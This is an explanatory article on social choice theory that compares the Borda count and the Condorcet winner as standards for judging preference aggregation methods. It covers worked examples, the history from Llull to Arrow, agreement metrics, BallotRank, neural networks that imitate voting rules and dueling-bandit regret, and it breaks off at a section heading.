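# The Borda count and the Condorcet winner as standards for judging preference aggregation methods

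## What are the Borda count and the Condorcet winner, and what does it mean to judge a method by them?

The Borda count and the Condorcet winner are two ways to decide which option a group prefers when its members rank the options differently. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, and the option with the most points wins. The Condorcet winner is the option that a majority prefers to each of the others in one-on-one comparisons. Both are named after eighteenth-century French academicians and belong to social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Researchers also use them as standards for judging newer methods. The same rankings can produce different winners under the two standards, so a method that looks right by one may look wrong by the other.

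### The problem and its vocabulary

Suppose several people rank several options, and the group needs one outcome. If there are only two options, the obvious choice is the one that more than half the people prefer. May proved in 1952, as McLean recounts in *Precursors to Public Choice* (2019), that simple majority rule is the only procedure for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, works for every combination of preferences and responds positively to added support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* observes that with three or more options, "supported by more than half" has several possible meanings, and that these lead to different winners.

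An option is anything that the group can choose, such as a candidate, a policy or an AI model's response. A voter is any source of preferences that counts towards the result, whether or not it is a person. In *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)* (2019), the voters are machine-learning programs that sort items into categories, and the options are the categories. Each voter supplies a ranking, which places every option above or below every other. A voter who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings. An aggregation method is a procedure that turns a profile, or comparisons drawn from it, into a collective choice, a collective ranking or a lottery over the options.

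### Five voters, two winners

Suppose five voters rank three options, X, Y and Z. Three voters rank them X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X.

An option's Borda score is the total number of points it gets when each voter gives it one point for every option they rank below it. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. X gets 2 points from each of three voters and none from the other two, for a score of 6. Y gets 1 point from each of the three and 2 from each of the other two, for a score of 7. Z has two second places, for a score of 2. Y has the highest score, so it is the Borda winner.

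In pairwise comparisons, X beats Y by 3 votes to 2 and Z by 3 to 2, so X is the Condorcet winner. Y beats Z by 5 to 0, but the size of that win does not change its loss to X. A majority of voters, three of the five, even rank X first, yet X does not win under the Borda count.

The Borda count and the Condorcet winner can both be calculated from the same head-to-head counts, even though the Borda count is usually defined by places in the ranking. Each entry in the table is the number of voters who prefer the option on the left to the option at the top.

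| | over X | over Y | over Z | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

The row sums are the Borda scores, because a voter gives Y one point for each option ranked below it, and each of those points is also one vote for Y in a head-to-head contest. The total is therefore the same whether one counts the points voter by voter or opponent by opponent. Borda proved this himself, and McLean calls the result "Borda's equivalence theorem". Let n be the number of voters and n(a, b) the number who rank a above b. The Borda score of a is the sum of n(a, b) over all other options b, and a is the Condorcet winner if n(a, b) is greater than n/2 for every other option b.

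Both rules start from the same table of pairwise votes. Borda's rule adds up the entries in each row, while Condorcet's principle depends only on whether each entry is above or below half the number of voters. This causes the disagreement in the example. Y gets 5 points from its unanimous win over Z, while X gets only 3 from its narrow win over Z, and that 2-point difference outweighs the one vote by which Y loses to X. Under Condorcet's principle, a 5 to 0 win and a 3 to 2 win count the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a larger example of the same kind, with 21 voters and four candidates. C beats B by 11 votes to 10 and is the Condorcet winner, but B has 44 Borda points to C's 38, mostly because all 21 voters prefer B to the weak candidate D and only 14 prefer C to D.

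Because the Borda count and the Condorcet winner are both computed from the same table, they can disagree only to a limited extent. The votes in each contest add up to n, so with m options the average Borda score is n(m − 1)/2, which is 5 in the five-voter example. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in each of its m − 1 contests, so its score must be above average, as X's score of 6 is. A Condorcet winner can therefore lose the Borda count but can never come last. Similarly, an option that loses all its contests scores below average and can never be the Borda winner.

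### When majorities run in a circle

A Condorcet winner does not always exist. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a majority cycle. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters would prefer the same other option.

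"Choose the Condorcet winner" is therefore an incomplete instruction, because some profiles have no such winner. A method that always gives an answer also needs a rule for cycles. In the three-voter case, no fair rule can single out a winner, because the profile is symmetrical. Every option has one first place, one second and one last, and every Borda score is 3. Most cycles, however, are lopsided. Condorcet gave an example with 60 voters, which *The French Connection* (Barnett, 2021) translates and works through. A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. These majorities differ a good deal in size, and a further rule could use those differences to choose a winner.

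One remedy is Black's procedure, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Two other remedies appear throughout the literature on judging aggregation methods.

The Copeland rule ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. The version in *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) gives each option half a point for a tie.

The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgments of the voters. Its winner is the option at the top of that ranking.

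Copeland and Kemeny are both Condorcet-consistent, which means that they always pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. Copeland does so because an option that wins all its contests has more wins than any other option. Kemeny does so because, if a ranking places the Condorcet winner below first place, moving it to first changes only pairs in which a majority prefers it, so the new ranking agrees with more of the voters' judgments. In the five-voter example, X has two Copeland wins, Y has one and Z has none. The ranking X, Y, Z agrees with 11 of the voters' 15 pairwise judgments (3 + 3 + 5), whereas Y, X, Z agrees with 10 and Y, Z, X with 9, so both rules choose X.

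The Copeland and Kemeny rules give different results for Condorcet's 60 voters. Each option wins exactly one pairwise contest, so the Copeland rule returns a three-way tie. It cannot break the tie because, as *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out, it disregards the margins by which options win and lose. The Kemeny rule uses the margins and picks the ranking B, C, A, which agrees with 104 of the 180 pairwise judgments, more than any other ranking, so B wins. B is also the Borda winner, with 69 points to A's 58 and C's 53. However, finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, as *Learning to Elect* (2021) notes, which in practice means that no one knows a procedure that stays fast for every profile as the number of options grows.

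### From Llull to Arrow

Both ideas are much older than Borda and Condorcet. Ramon Llull, a Catalan mathematician and missionary born around 1232, wanted religious communities to choose their leaders by comparing the candidates two at a time. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) edited and translated his texts in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*. In the most detailed text, the two candidates being compared leave the hall, the others state on oath which of the two is worthier, and someone marks a dot beside the winner's letter. For 16 candidates this takes 120 comparisons, and the person with the most dots is elected. This is essentially the Copeland rule, about seven centuries before Copeland. In a chapter of his novel *Blanquerna*, Llull wrote less clearly that the winner should have "the most votes in the most cells". McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, show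 that one can read this as an order either to count wins, as in Copeland's rule, or to add up votes, as in Borda's.

In 1434 the German churchman Nicholas of Cusa proposed that the electors of the Holy Roman Emperor rank all n candidates, giving 1 point to the lowest and so on up to n points for the highest, and that the candidate with the highest total win. This is the Borda count with one extra point for each candidate on every ballot, which doesn't change the result. Nicholas knew one of Llull's papers, and the only surviving copy seems to be in Nicholas's handwriting. McLean and colleagues believe that he departed from Llull on purpose. Their textual evidence is thin, since it rests largely on his unusual use of one word, but the difference in setting supports them. Llull had in mind a community whose members trusted one another and voted openly, while Nicholas prescribed a secret ballot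 for rival princes who would scheme if they could.

Both proposals were then forgotten until the French Enlightenment. Jean-Charles de Borda, a military engineer, presented his method to the Royal Academy of Sciences in 1770, and the minutes record no discussion. He was criticizing the ordinary election, now usually called plurality voting, in which each person names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. He imagined 21 voters, of whom 8 put A first, 7 put B first and 6 put C first. A wins the ordinary election, although the other 13 voters all put A last. Borda's method gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for last, so C wins with 47 points to B's 42 and A's 37. C also beats both A and B by 13 votes to 8 in head-to-head comparisons, so Borda and Condorcet would have agreed on this example.

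The Marquis de Condorcet was the Academy's secretary and no friend of Borda's. According to McLean, he had Borda's paper printed in 1784 in order to rebut it in his own *Essai* of 1785, which set out the majority cycle. In 1788 he strengthened his objection with an example of 81 voters in which Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40, but Paul has 109 Borda points to Peter's 101. Condorcet complained that the points method mixes votes comparing Peter with Paul and votes comparing either of them with a third man, Jack, who has no bearing on which of the two is better. The Institut de France, the Academy's successor after the Revolution, nonetheless adopted Borda's rule for electing its members in 1796. It dropped the rule in 1800, after Napoleon intervened. By then voters had discovered that they could help their favourite by ranking his most dangerous rivals last.

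One of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem rules out what Condorcet complained about in the case of Jack. The theorem covers methods that turn any possible set of voters' rankings into one collective ranking. The online essay *A voting theory primer for rationalists* states Arrow's three conditions informally. First, if every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place that option higher. Second, the collective order of two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two, which is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Third, no single voter may dictate the result. Arrow proved that no method meets all three conditions when there are three or more options.

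The five-voter example shows how the Borda count violates independence. If the two voters who rank Y, Z, X switch to Y, X, Z, no one has changed their view of X against Y. But X's score rises from 6 to 8 while Y's stays at 7, so the Borda order of X and Y reverses. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence because each contest depends on only two options. In a majority cycle, however, the contests do not produce a ranking, and any rule that repairs the cycle must order some pair by something other than its pairwise majority. If the three voters in the cycle settle on A, for example, two of them prefer C to A, and without B a majority vote would have chosen C.

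The theorem shows what can happen on some profile, but not how often it happens, and it does not imply that all rules are equally good. It does rule out any method based on rankings having every property that people want, so anyone who prefers Borda to Condorcet, or the reverse, has to explain which failing matters less. Opinion remains divided. The online primer calls Borda the "clear loser" of the eighteenth-century exchange and adds that most voting theorists agree, though that claim is an impression rather than a survey result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the debate unsettled and names serious defenders on each side, among them Donald Saari and Michael Dummett for the Borda winner, and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams for the Condorcet winner.

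### Three ways to use a reference rule

Researchers who judge an aggregation method by one of these rules, the reference rule, treat that rule's outcome as the standard. But "judging by Borda" or "judging by Condorcet" can mean at least three things, each calling for different evidence.

The reference rule can be used as a requirement that a method choose the same winner on every profile where the rule produces one. Condorcet consistency is a requirement of this sort. Showing that a method meets it takes a proof covering all profiles, but a single counterexample, as Barnett stresses, is enough to show that it does not. The five-voter example proves that the Borda count is not Condorcet-consistent. Any Condorcet-consistent method must choose X in that example, so it cannot always pick the Borda winner, and no method can meet both requirements.

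Researchers can instead measure how often a method matches the reference rule. For Condorcet's principle, the usual measure is Condorcet efficiency, the share of profiles with a Condorcet winner in which the method picks that option. A method that fails the requirement can still have a high Condorcet efficiency if the profiles on which it goes wrong are rare. However, the result depends on which profiles the researcher looks at. For example, the Borda count has a Condorcet efficiency of zero on the five-voter profile alone.

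A third use is diagnosis, in which the researcher wants to know which familiar rule a method resembles, without necessarily thinking that rule is correct. The question suits methods that nobody designed as voting rules, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model to produce responses that score highly on a second model fitted to people's comparisons. It also suits neural networks that learn to pick winners from examples. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) reviews an experiment in which a small network learned from elections decided by plurality voting. With three options and seven voters, the network's choices matched plurality 86% of the time and the Borda count 95% of the time.

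How one describes that network depends on how the standard is used. If matching plurality was a requirement, the network failed. If plurality was a yardstick, the network scored 86%, which might be acceptable for some purposes. As a diagnosis, the result is that the network had come to behave more like the Borda count than like the rule it was trained on, which doesn't settle whether the change was an improvement. Because the two percentages add up to far more than 100, the network must have matched both rules on at least 81% of the test profiles, if both percentages come from the same set. Its choices on those profiles can't show which rule it was following. Only profiles where the rules choose different winners, as they do for the five voters, can show that.

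## How is a new aggregation method scored against these rules?

Condorcet consistency has to be proved, but most other scores are rates. A researcher runs the method on a set of profiles and counts how often its outcome agrees with the reference rule's. The same method can get very different scores depending on what counts as agreement and which profiles are used.

### Comparing winners and comparing rankings

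As a formula, Condorcet efficiency is

(profiles in which the method picks the Condorcet winner) ÷ (profiles that have a Condorcet winner).

Both numbers exclude profiles without a Condorcet winner. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou score methods the same way for any axiom, meaning a general property that a voting rule ought to have. The score is the share of profiles in which the method satisfies the axiom, counting only profiles to which the axiom applies. For their Condorcet axiom, the method must pick the Condorcet winner alone, so a tie that includes it counts as a failure.

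A researcher measuring agreement with the Borda winner can divide by the number of all profiles, since every profile has at least one Borda winner. Two options can tie for the highest score, so the researcher must still decide how to score ties. Hornischer and Terzopoulou report both identity accuracy, which requires the method's set of winners to match the reference rule's set exactly, and subset accuracy, which requires only that every option the method picks be among the reference rule's winners. One of their neural networks picked exactly the Copeland winners in 87.7% of 10,000 random profiles, and picked only Copeland winners, though not always all of them, in 95.3%.

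Many methods produce a full ranking, which a researcher can compare with a reference ranking, such as Kemeny's, by rank correlation. The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options that they put in opposite orders. Dividing it by the total number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2 for m options, gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1. Kendall's correlation, tau, is 1 minus twice the normalised distance, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Spearman's correlation, rho, is 1 − 6Σs²/(m(m² − 1)), where s is the difference between an option's positions in the two rankings. Because the differences are squared, one option that moves four places lowers rho more than four options that move one place each.

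In the five-voter example, the Kemeny ranking is X, Y, Z and the Borda ranking is Y, X, Z. They disagree on one of the three pairs, so the normalised distance is 1/3, tau is 1/3 and rho is 1/2. None of these measures depends on where in the ranking a disagreement falls. With ten options there are 45 pairs, so a method that swaps only the top two has a normalised distance of only 1/45, about 2%, even though it picks the wrong winner. Swapping only the bottom two gives the same distance.

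A researcher can report both kinds of score to guard against this. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) presents a method that gives each option a numerical rating and adjusts the ratings to minimise a smoothed version of the Kendall distance. The paper tests the method on 12,680 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and reports how often the top option is the Condorcet winner and how far the whole ranking is from Kemeny's. The method scored perfectly on both for profiles with two or three options. The paper also includes the five-voter example, with different letters, and the method ranks its options X, Y, Z.

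### Choices that move the score

Data from real elections is scarce, so researchers often generate profiles at random from a chosen model. Under impartial culture, each voter is equally likely to have any of the possible rankings. In the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ raised to the power of its Kendall distance from a central ranking, so when φ is below 1, more distant rankings are less likely. At φ = 1 this is impartial culture, and near 0 almost every voter has the central ranking. Spatial models place voters and options at random on a plane, and each voter prefers the nearer options. In urn models, each voter draws a ranking from an urn, and extra copies of that ranking are added before the next draw, so later voters tend to resemble earlier ones. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues,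 2024) surveys which models and election sizes appear in papers at three AI conferences, to make these largely unspoken conventions explicit.

Agreeing with a rule's winner 80% of the time is a greater achievement with ten options than with three, because a random guess would pick that winner one time in ten, compared with one time in three.

Two aggregation methods can produce similar rankings largely because they break ties the same way. In *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) compared several ways of turning plurality scores into a ranking, using random profiles with 100 voters and 10 options. For each profile, they drew one random ranking and used it to break every tie in every method. When the voters had very similar preferences, most options received no first-place votes and tied at zero. Ranking by plurality score then gave much the same result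 as repeatedly removing the option with the lowest plurality score, largely because both methods used the same random ranking to break these ties.

The way a researcher handles profiles without a Condorcet winner can change which of two methods looks better. Suppose a test has 100 profiles with three options each, of which 80 have a Condorcet winner and 20 have a majority cycle that leaves all three options tied under the Copeland rule. Method F picks the Condorcet winner in 76 of the 80 and the Borda winner in 4 of the 20. Method G picks the Condorcet winner in 72 of the 80 and the Borda winner in 18 of the 20.

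| What happens to the 20 cyclic profiles | Method F | Method G |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out (Condorcet efficiency) | 76/80 = 95% | 72/80 = 90% |
| Count each one as a miss | 76/100 = 76% | 72/100 = 72% |
| Accept any Copeland winner | 96/100 = 96% | 92/100 = 92% |
| Require the Borda winner (Black's procedure) | 80/100 = 80% | 90/100 = 90% |

F's score ranges from 76% to 96% depending on how cycles are treated, although its choices never change, and G overtakes it under Black's procedure. The Copeland treatment adds 20 percentage points to both methods' scores because it counts any choice in these cycles as correct.

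### BallotRank: a perfect score and what lies behind it

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) adapts PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages by the links between them. PageRank models a reader who clicks links at random, and ranks each page by the share of time the reader spends there. BallotRank replaces the pages with options and links the loser of each head-to-head contest to the winner, weighting the link by the margin of victory.

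In the five-voter example, Z loses to Y by 5 votes and to X by 1, so a reader at Z moves to Y with probability 5/6 and to X with probability 1/6. Each option also has a link to itself, weighted by the option's share of all the winning margins in the election. Y has 5 of the 7 votes of winning margin, so its link to itself has weight 5/7, while its link to X has weight 1. A reader at Y therefore stays there with probability 5/12 and moves to X with probability 7/12. X has no losses, so a reader who reaches X stays there. Todd and Volić added the self-links to handle cycles. Without them, the three members of a cycle would always tie, because a reader at any of them would always move to the option that beat it, whatever the margin.

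The last ingredient is a damping parameter, d. At each step the reader follows a link with probability d and otherwise jumps to an option picked at random. With m options, the score of option a is

BR(a) = (1 − d)/m + d × Σ p(b, a) × BR(b),

where p(b, a) is the probability that a reader who follows a link from b arrives at a, and the sum runs over all options b, including a itself. At the conventional setting of d = 0.85, X scores about 0.82 in the five-voter example, Y 0.13 and Z 0.05. At d = 1, X scores 1 and the others 0. The same thing happens at d = 1 whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Every other option has a link to it and no link leads away from it, so sooner or later the reader ends up there for good. This argument covers all profiles and proves that the undamped method is Condorcet-consistent. When d is lower, the random jumps keep returning the reader to losing options, and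 an option that beats those by wide margins can collect a good deal of the traffic. Todd and Volić accept that the damped method might therefore miss a Condorcet winner.

The search for cases where BallotRank misses the Condorcet winner covered 538 American elections, 1,070 Scottish council elections, 328 Australian elections and 22,309 polls from a free internet voting service. Of the polls, 16,425 (73.62%) had a Condorcet winner. These polls were mostly small, with an average of 33 ballots and nine options. Together with the political elections, they gave 18,345 profiles with a Condorcet winner, and BallotRank found that winner every time at each value of d tested (0.5, 0.85, 0.999 and 1).

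The results at d = 1 check the software but add nothing to the proof. Those at the lower settings are evidence that BallotRank rarely misses the Condorcet winner in data of this kind. But the score leaves out the 5,884 polls that had no Condorcet winner, and any Condorcet-consistent method, including Copeland and Kemeny, would also have scored 100%. Telling BallotRank apart from these methods requires looking at the cycles.

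Sixteen of the political elections had no Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić compared BallotRank on these with three Condorcet-consistent methods: ranked pairs, Schulze's method and minimax, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. They report that BallotRank agreed with the others in only six elections, and see the difference as a strength because BallotRank uses more of the information in the profile. But the count of six looks too low. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race, Arab lost to Worlobah by 15 votes, Worlobah lost to Gordon by 73 and Gordon lost to Arab by 225. Arab's worst defeat is the smallest, so minimax by margins should pick Arab, as BallotRank does, but the comparison lists Worlobah as the minimax winner. The minimax winner listed for a 2022 council election in Aberdeenshire does not fit the margins either.

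The Aberdeenshire election also shows that BallotRank's winner can depend on d. Three candidates beat all the others and formed a cycle among themselves. BallotRank picks Smith when d is at most 0.85 and Grant when it is higher. Smith had the largest total margin of victory, mostly from heavy wins over weak candidates, and the random jumps make those wins count. Grant had the narrowest defeat within the cycle, which decides the result when d is high and the jumps are rare.

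In a footnote, Todd and Volić mention an earlier version with a different formula for the self-links, which they abandoned because it did not always find the Condorcet winner. It must have failed at settings below 1, because at d = 1 the Condorcet winner absorbs everything regardless of the weights on the other options' self-links. The final version's perfect score is therefore weaker evidence than a first attempt's would have been, since they had already used the same standard to choose the design. Tuning a method to its test is a common problem when one rule is the only standard.

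### Neural networks that imitate voting rules

BallotRank's inventors could read a guarantee off its construction. A neural network trained on examples offers no such formula to inspect, so researchers have leaned more heavily on rates of agreement. Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2020), in *Voting*, ran the experiment in which networks trained on plurality elections ended up closer to the Borda count. They generated 1,000 profiles under impartial culture, labelled each with its winner or winners under one rule, trained small networks on them and then tested the networks on fresh profiles. For three options and seven voters, the networks' choices matched three familiar rules at these rates:

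| Trained to pick | Match with Borda | Match with Copeland | Match with plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winners | 94.36% | 96.12% | 86.82% |
| Borda winners | 96.50% | 93.60% | 86.08% |
| Plurality winners | 95.64% | 94.44% | 86.24% |

In the last column, networks trained on plurality winners matched the plurality rule barely more often than those trained on Borda winners, and slightly less often than those trained on Condorcet winners. A match of 86% is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to imitate plurality, because the rules agree on so many profiles that networks trained on the other two reached about the same figure.

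The form of the input probably partly explains the result. Burka and colleagues gave the networks each voter's ranking as a list of pairwise judgments, with a 1 or a 0 for every pair of options. They had rejected a listing by position because it would favour Borda. Yet a Borda score is also a sum of pairwise judgments, which is about the easiest thing for a network to compute from such a list. To find a plurality winner, the network has to combine several judgments to identify each voter's first choice, and the Copeland rule requires a separate majority count for each pair. Burka and colleagues warn that the result may only reflect a fit between their networks and the linear structure of the Borda count.

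The amount of training data matters too. With 3,000 training profiles and three options, the networks trained on Condorcet winners matched the Copeland rule 97.43% of the time. With four options, they matched Borda more often than Copeland until they were trained on about 1,100 profiles, and with five, Borda was still slightly ahead at 3,000, by 89.17% to 88.35%. Networks trained on plurality stayed closer to Borda at every sample size. In theory, a network of this kind will learn any rule given enough examples. The networks in *Learning to Elect*, whose architecture makes the order of the voters irrelevant, imitated several rules almost perfectly when trained on much more data. The resemblance to Borda is therefore a finding about networks with a certain design and limited training, not about neural networks in general.

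Hornischer and Terzopoulou asked whether neural networks that accurately imitate voting rules also share those rules' properties. They trained three kinds of network on elections with up to 77 voters and seven options, then tested them on two axioms. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same when voters swap ballots. Neutrality requires that renaming the options change the result only by renaming the winners in the same way. Plurality, Borda and Copeland satisfy both axioms on every profile. One network trained on plurality gave the wrong set of winners on only 4.6% of test profiles, but it violated neutrality on 19.5%. Two of the three kinds of network also violated anonymity on a large share of profiles. Adding copies of the training elections with the voters or options renamed did not reliably fix either problem.

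The neutrality test is stricter than the accuracy test, because Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried 50 renamings of each profile and counted a single inconsistent answer as a violation. A network that erred at random on 4.6% of profiles would pass all 50 renamings less than a tenth of the time. The actual network passed on about four profiles in five, so its errors must have clustered on certain profiles. It still did not follow the plurality rule, which never treats two options differently because of their names. The third kind of network satisfied anonymity perfectly, and would have done so without training, because it averages the voters' rankings before doing anything else, so swapping ballots cannot affect the result.

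A network that imitates a rule poorly can even pick the Condorcet winner more often than the rule does. In one of these tests, the network picked the Condorcet winner in 79.75% of the profiles that had one, while the rule it was copying did so in 73.25%. If a method agrees closely with a rule or has a high Condorcet efficiency, users can expect similar results on profiles like those in the test. These scores do not show that the method reaches its answers the way the rule does, or that it will keep agreeing with the rule on other kinds of profiles.

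### Learning from one comparison at a time

BallotRank and the neural networks receive the whole profile at once. A website that uses its visitors' choices to decide which search results to show learns preferences one comparison at a time, and it has to show results while it learns. Researchers call this the dueling bandits problem, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine whose payout a gambler can learn only by playing. In each of T rounds, the learner picks two of K options and sees which one a user prefers. Researchers score the learner by its regret, the total loss from not showing the best option in every round.

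The "best" option can mean either the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner. Let P(i, j) be the probability that a user prefers option i to option j. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) uses the Condorcet winner, c, as the standard. If the learner shows x and y, the regret for that round is the average of P(c, x) − ½ and P(c, y) − ½. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) uses the Borda winner. Let b(i) be the probability that i beats another option picked at random, which is the Borda score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If w is the option with the highest b, the regret for the round is b(w) − ½[b(x) + b(y)].

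Suppose that in each round one of the five voters, picked at random, answers the question. Then b is 0.6 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.2 for Z. A learner that settles on X, and shows it in both places every time, has no Condorcet regret but a Borda regret of 0.1 per round, or 100 after 1,000 rounds. A learner that does the same with Y has no Borda regret but a Condorcet regret of 100 after 1,000 rounds, and no learner can keep both totals low.

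The Borda target is also harder to learn. The learner can establish that a majority prefers X to Y by comparing only those two. To establish that Y has the higher Borda score, it must also compare each of them with Z. A round with Y and Z adds 0.25 to the Borda regret, and a round with X and Z adds 0.3. According to Saha and colleagues, the general difficulty is that the identity of the Borda winner may depend entirely on comparisons with options already known to be poor.

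A rough calculation shows the effect on the regret bounds. Let Δ be the gap between the best option and a rival. Because each answer is noisy, it takes about 1/Δ² comparisons to tell the two apart. Under the Condorcet standard, each comparison between them adds only about Δ to the regret, so the total is about 1/Δ. Under the Borda standard, each informative comparison may add a fixed amount of regret however close the contest is, and the total stays near 1/Δ². If the gaps can be arbitrarily small, the learner has to choose how long to explore. After N exploratory rounds, each adding a fixed amount of regret, the scores are estimated to within about 1/√N, and the learner may lose that much in each remaining round. Over T rounds, the total regret is therefore about N + T/√N, which is smallest when N is about T^(2/3) and is then also about T^(2/3).

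The proven bounds agree with this sketch. In the table, Δᵢ is the gap for option i under the relevant standard, and the bounds omit constant factors.

| | Regret against the Condorcet winner | Regret against the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preferences | Σ (log T)/Δᵢ | at least Σ (log T)/Δᵢ² |
| Preferences that may change every round | √(KT) | K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithms |

Saha and Gaillard were the first to reach the optimal Condorcet bound for fixed preferences. Their algorithm also achieves the √(KT) bound when preferences change, and it works without advance information about which case applies. It uses two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one for each place in the pair, and each copy learns from its wins and losses against the other. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) proves the lower bound in the table for the Borda standard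 with fixed preferences and gives an algorithm whose regret is within about a factor of K of it. With 10 options and a million rounds, the formulas for changing preferences come to roughly 3,200 for the Condorcet standard and 21,500 for the Borda standard.

The two kinds of regret measure different losses, so these figures don't make the Condorcet winner the better standard. The Condorcet bounds also assume that a Condorcet winner exists, and Akash and colleagues point out that MSLR-WEB10k, a widely used search-engine dataset, has none. Their bound for changing preferences assumes that the same option remains the Condorcet winner in every round. Saha and colleagues chose the Borda standard partly because that assumption would rule out much of the change they wanted to study.

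The bound also depends on whether both displayed options count toward regret or only one. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* that if both count, Borda regret can grow as fast as T^(2/3) even when preferences are fixed. If only one counts, a learner can pair the option it is testing with a random opponent without adding regret, and the regret falls to about √T. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) makes a similar distinction for Condorcet regret. Weak regret is zero in any round that includes the Condorcet winner, while strong regret is zero only if the learner shows the Condorcet winner in both places. In the five-voter example, a learner that showed X and Z in every round would have no weak regret, but in each round it would have some strong regret and a Borda regret of 0.3.

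## How often do the two rules disagree, and what predicts it?

The choice between the two standards matters only when a profile's Borda and Condorcet winners differ, or when it has a Borda winner but no Condorcet winner. These two cases have different causes, and one may be common in data where the other is rare.

### How far apart the winners can be

With n voters and m options, the average Borda score is n(m − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner always scores above this average, so it never comes last in the Borda count. A Condorcet loser, an option that loses all its head-to-head contests, always scores below the average, so it never wins. A Condorcet loser can win under plurality voting, however. In Borda's own example of 21 voters, A won the plurality vote but lost to both rivals head to head.

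A Condorcet winner can still finish second to last under the Borda count. Suppose seven voters rank four options. Two rank them X, Y, W, Z, two rank them X, W, Y, Z, two rank them Y, W, Z, X, and one ranks them W, Y, Z, X. X is the Condorcet winner because it beats every rival by 4 votes to 3, but its 12 Borda points put it third, behind Y with 14 and W with 13 and ahead of only Z with 3.

This profile and the five-voter example have the same design. One option wins all its contests narrowly, while another loses narrowly to it and beats weaker options by a wide margin. Suppose a share p of the voters rank X first and Y second among m options, and the rest rank Y first and X last. X averages p(m − 1) points per voter. Y gets m − 2 points from each voter in the first group and m − 1 from each in the second, an average of m − 1 − p. Y therefore wins the Borda count whenever p is below (m − 1)/m.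 With three options the threshold is two thirds, so X loses the five-voter example even though 60% of voters favour it. With ten options the threshold is 90%. If 89 of 100 voters put X first and the other 11 put it last, X gets 801 points and Y gets 811.

With m options and n voters, a Condorcet winner that takes more than a share (m − 1)/m of the votes in every pairwise contest is also the Borda winner. Its Borda score exceeds n(m − 1)²/m. Any rival gets fewer than n/m votes against it and at most n in each of its other m − 2 contests, for a total below n(m − 1)²/m. The required share grows with the number of options because each new option is another opponent against which a rival can collect points.

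### Preferences that guarantee agreement

The two rules can also agree because of the pattern of the margins, even when the margins are small. One such pattern is strong stochastic transitivity. Let P(a, b) be the share of voters who prefer a to b. Preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if, whenever P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both at least ½, P(a, c) is at least as large as both. For example, if 55% of voters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, at least 70% must prefer A to C.

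Akash and colleagues give a short proof that, in that case, a Condorcet winner c has the highest Borda score. They compare c with any rival i by how each does against a third option j.

- If i gets at least half the votes against j, then c beats i and i at least ties with j, so the condition makes P(c, j) at least as large as P(i, j).
- If i gets less than half against j, c does better, because c gets more than half against everyone.

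Option c gets more votes than i in their head-to-head contest and does at least as well as i against every third option, so c has the higher total.

The two rules choose the same winner when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The model gives each option a score s and sets the share preferring a to b at P(a, b) = 1/(1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b))), which depends only on the difference between the scores. If s(a) ≥ s(b) ≥ s(c), the gap between a and c is at least as large as the other two gaps, so P(a, c) is at least as large as P(a, b) and P(b, c). Such preferences contain no cycles, and the option with the highest score wins under both rules. A researcher can still fit the model to preferences that don't follow the formula, but the two rules may then disagree.

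In the five-voter example, X gets 60% against Y, and Y gets 100% against Z. Strong stochastic transitivity would require X to get 100% against Z, but X gets 60%. A weaker condition requires only that X's share against Z be at least as large as the smaller of the other two shares. The example meets this condition even though the two rules disagree, so the condition does not ensure agreement. The strong condition is not necessary for agreement either. If one of the two voters who rank Y first joins the majority, X wins the Borda count by 8 points to 6. X then gets 80% against each rival, which still falls short of the 100% against Z that the strong condition requires.

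Another well-known condition, single-peakedness, rules out cycles. Preferences are single-peaked if one can place the options on a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, such preferences always produce a Condorcet winner. The five-voter example is single-peaked, with the options in the order X, Y, Z, but the two rules still choose different winners. The absence of cycles in a group's preferences is therefore not evidence that Borda and Condorcet agree.

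### What random voters do

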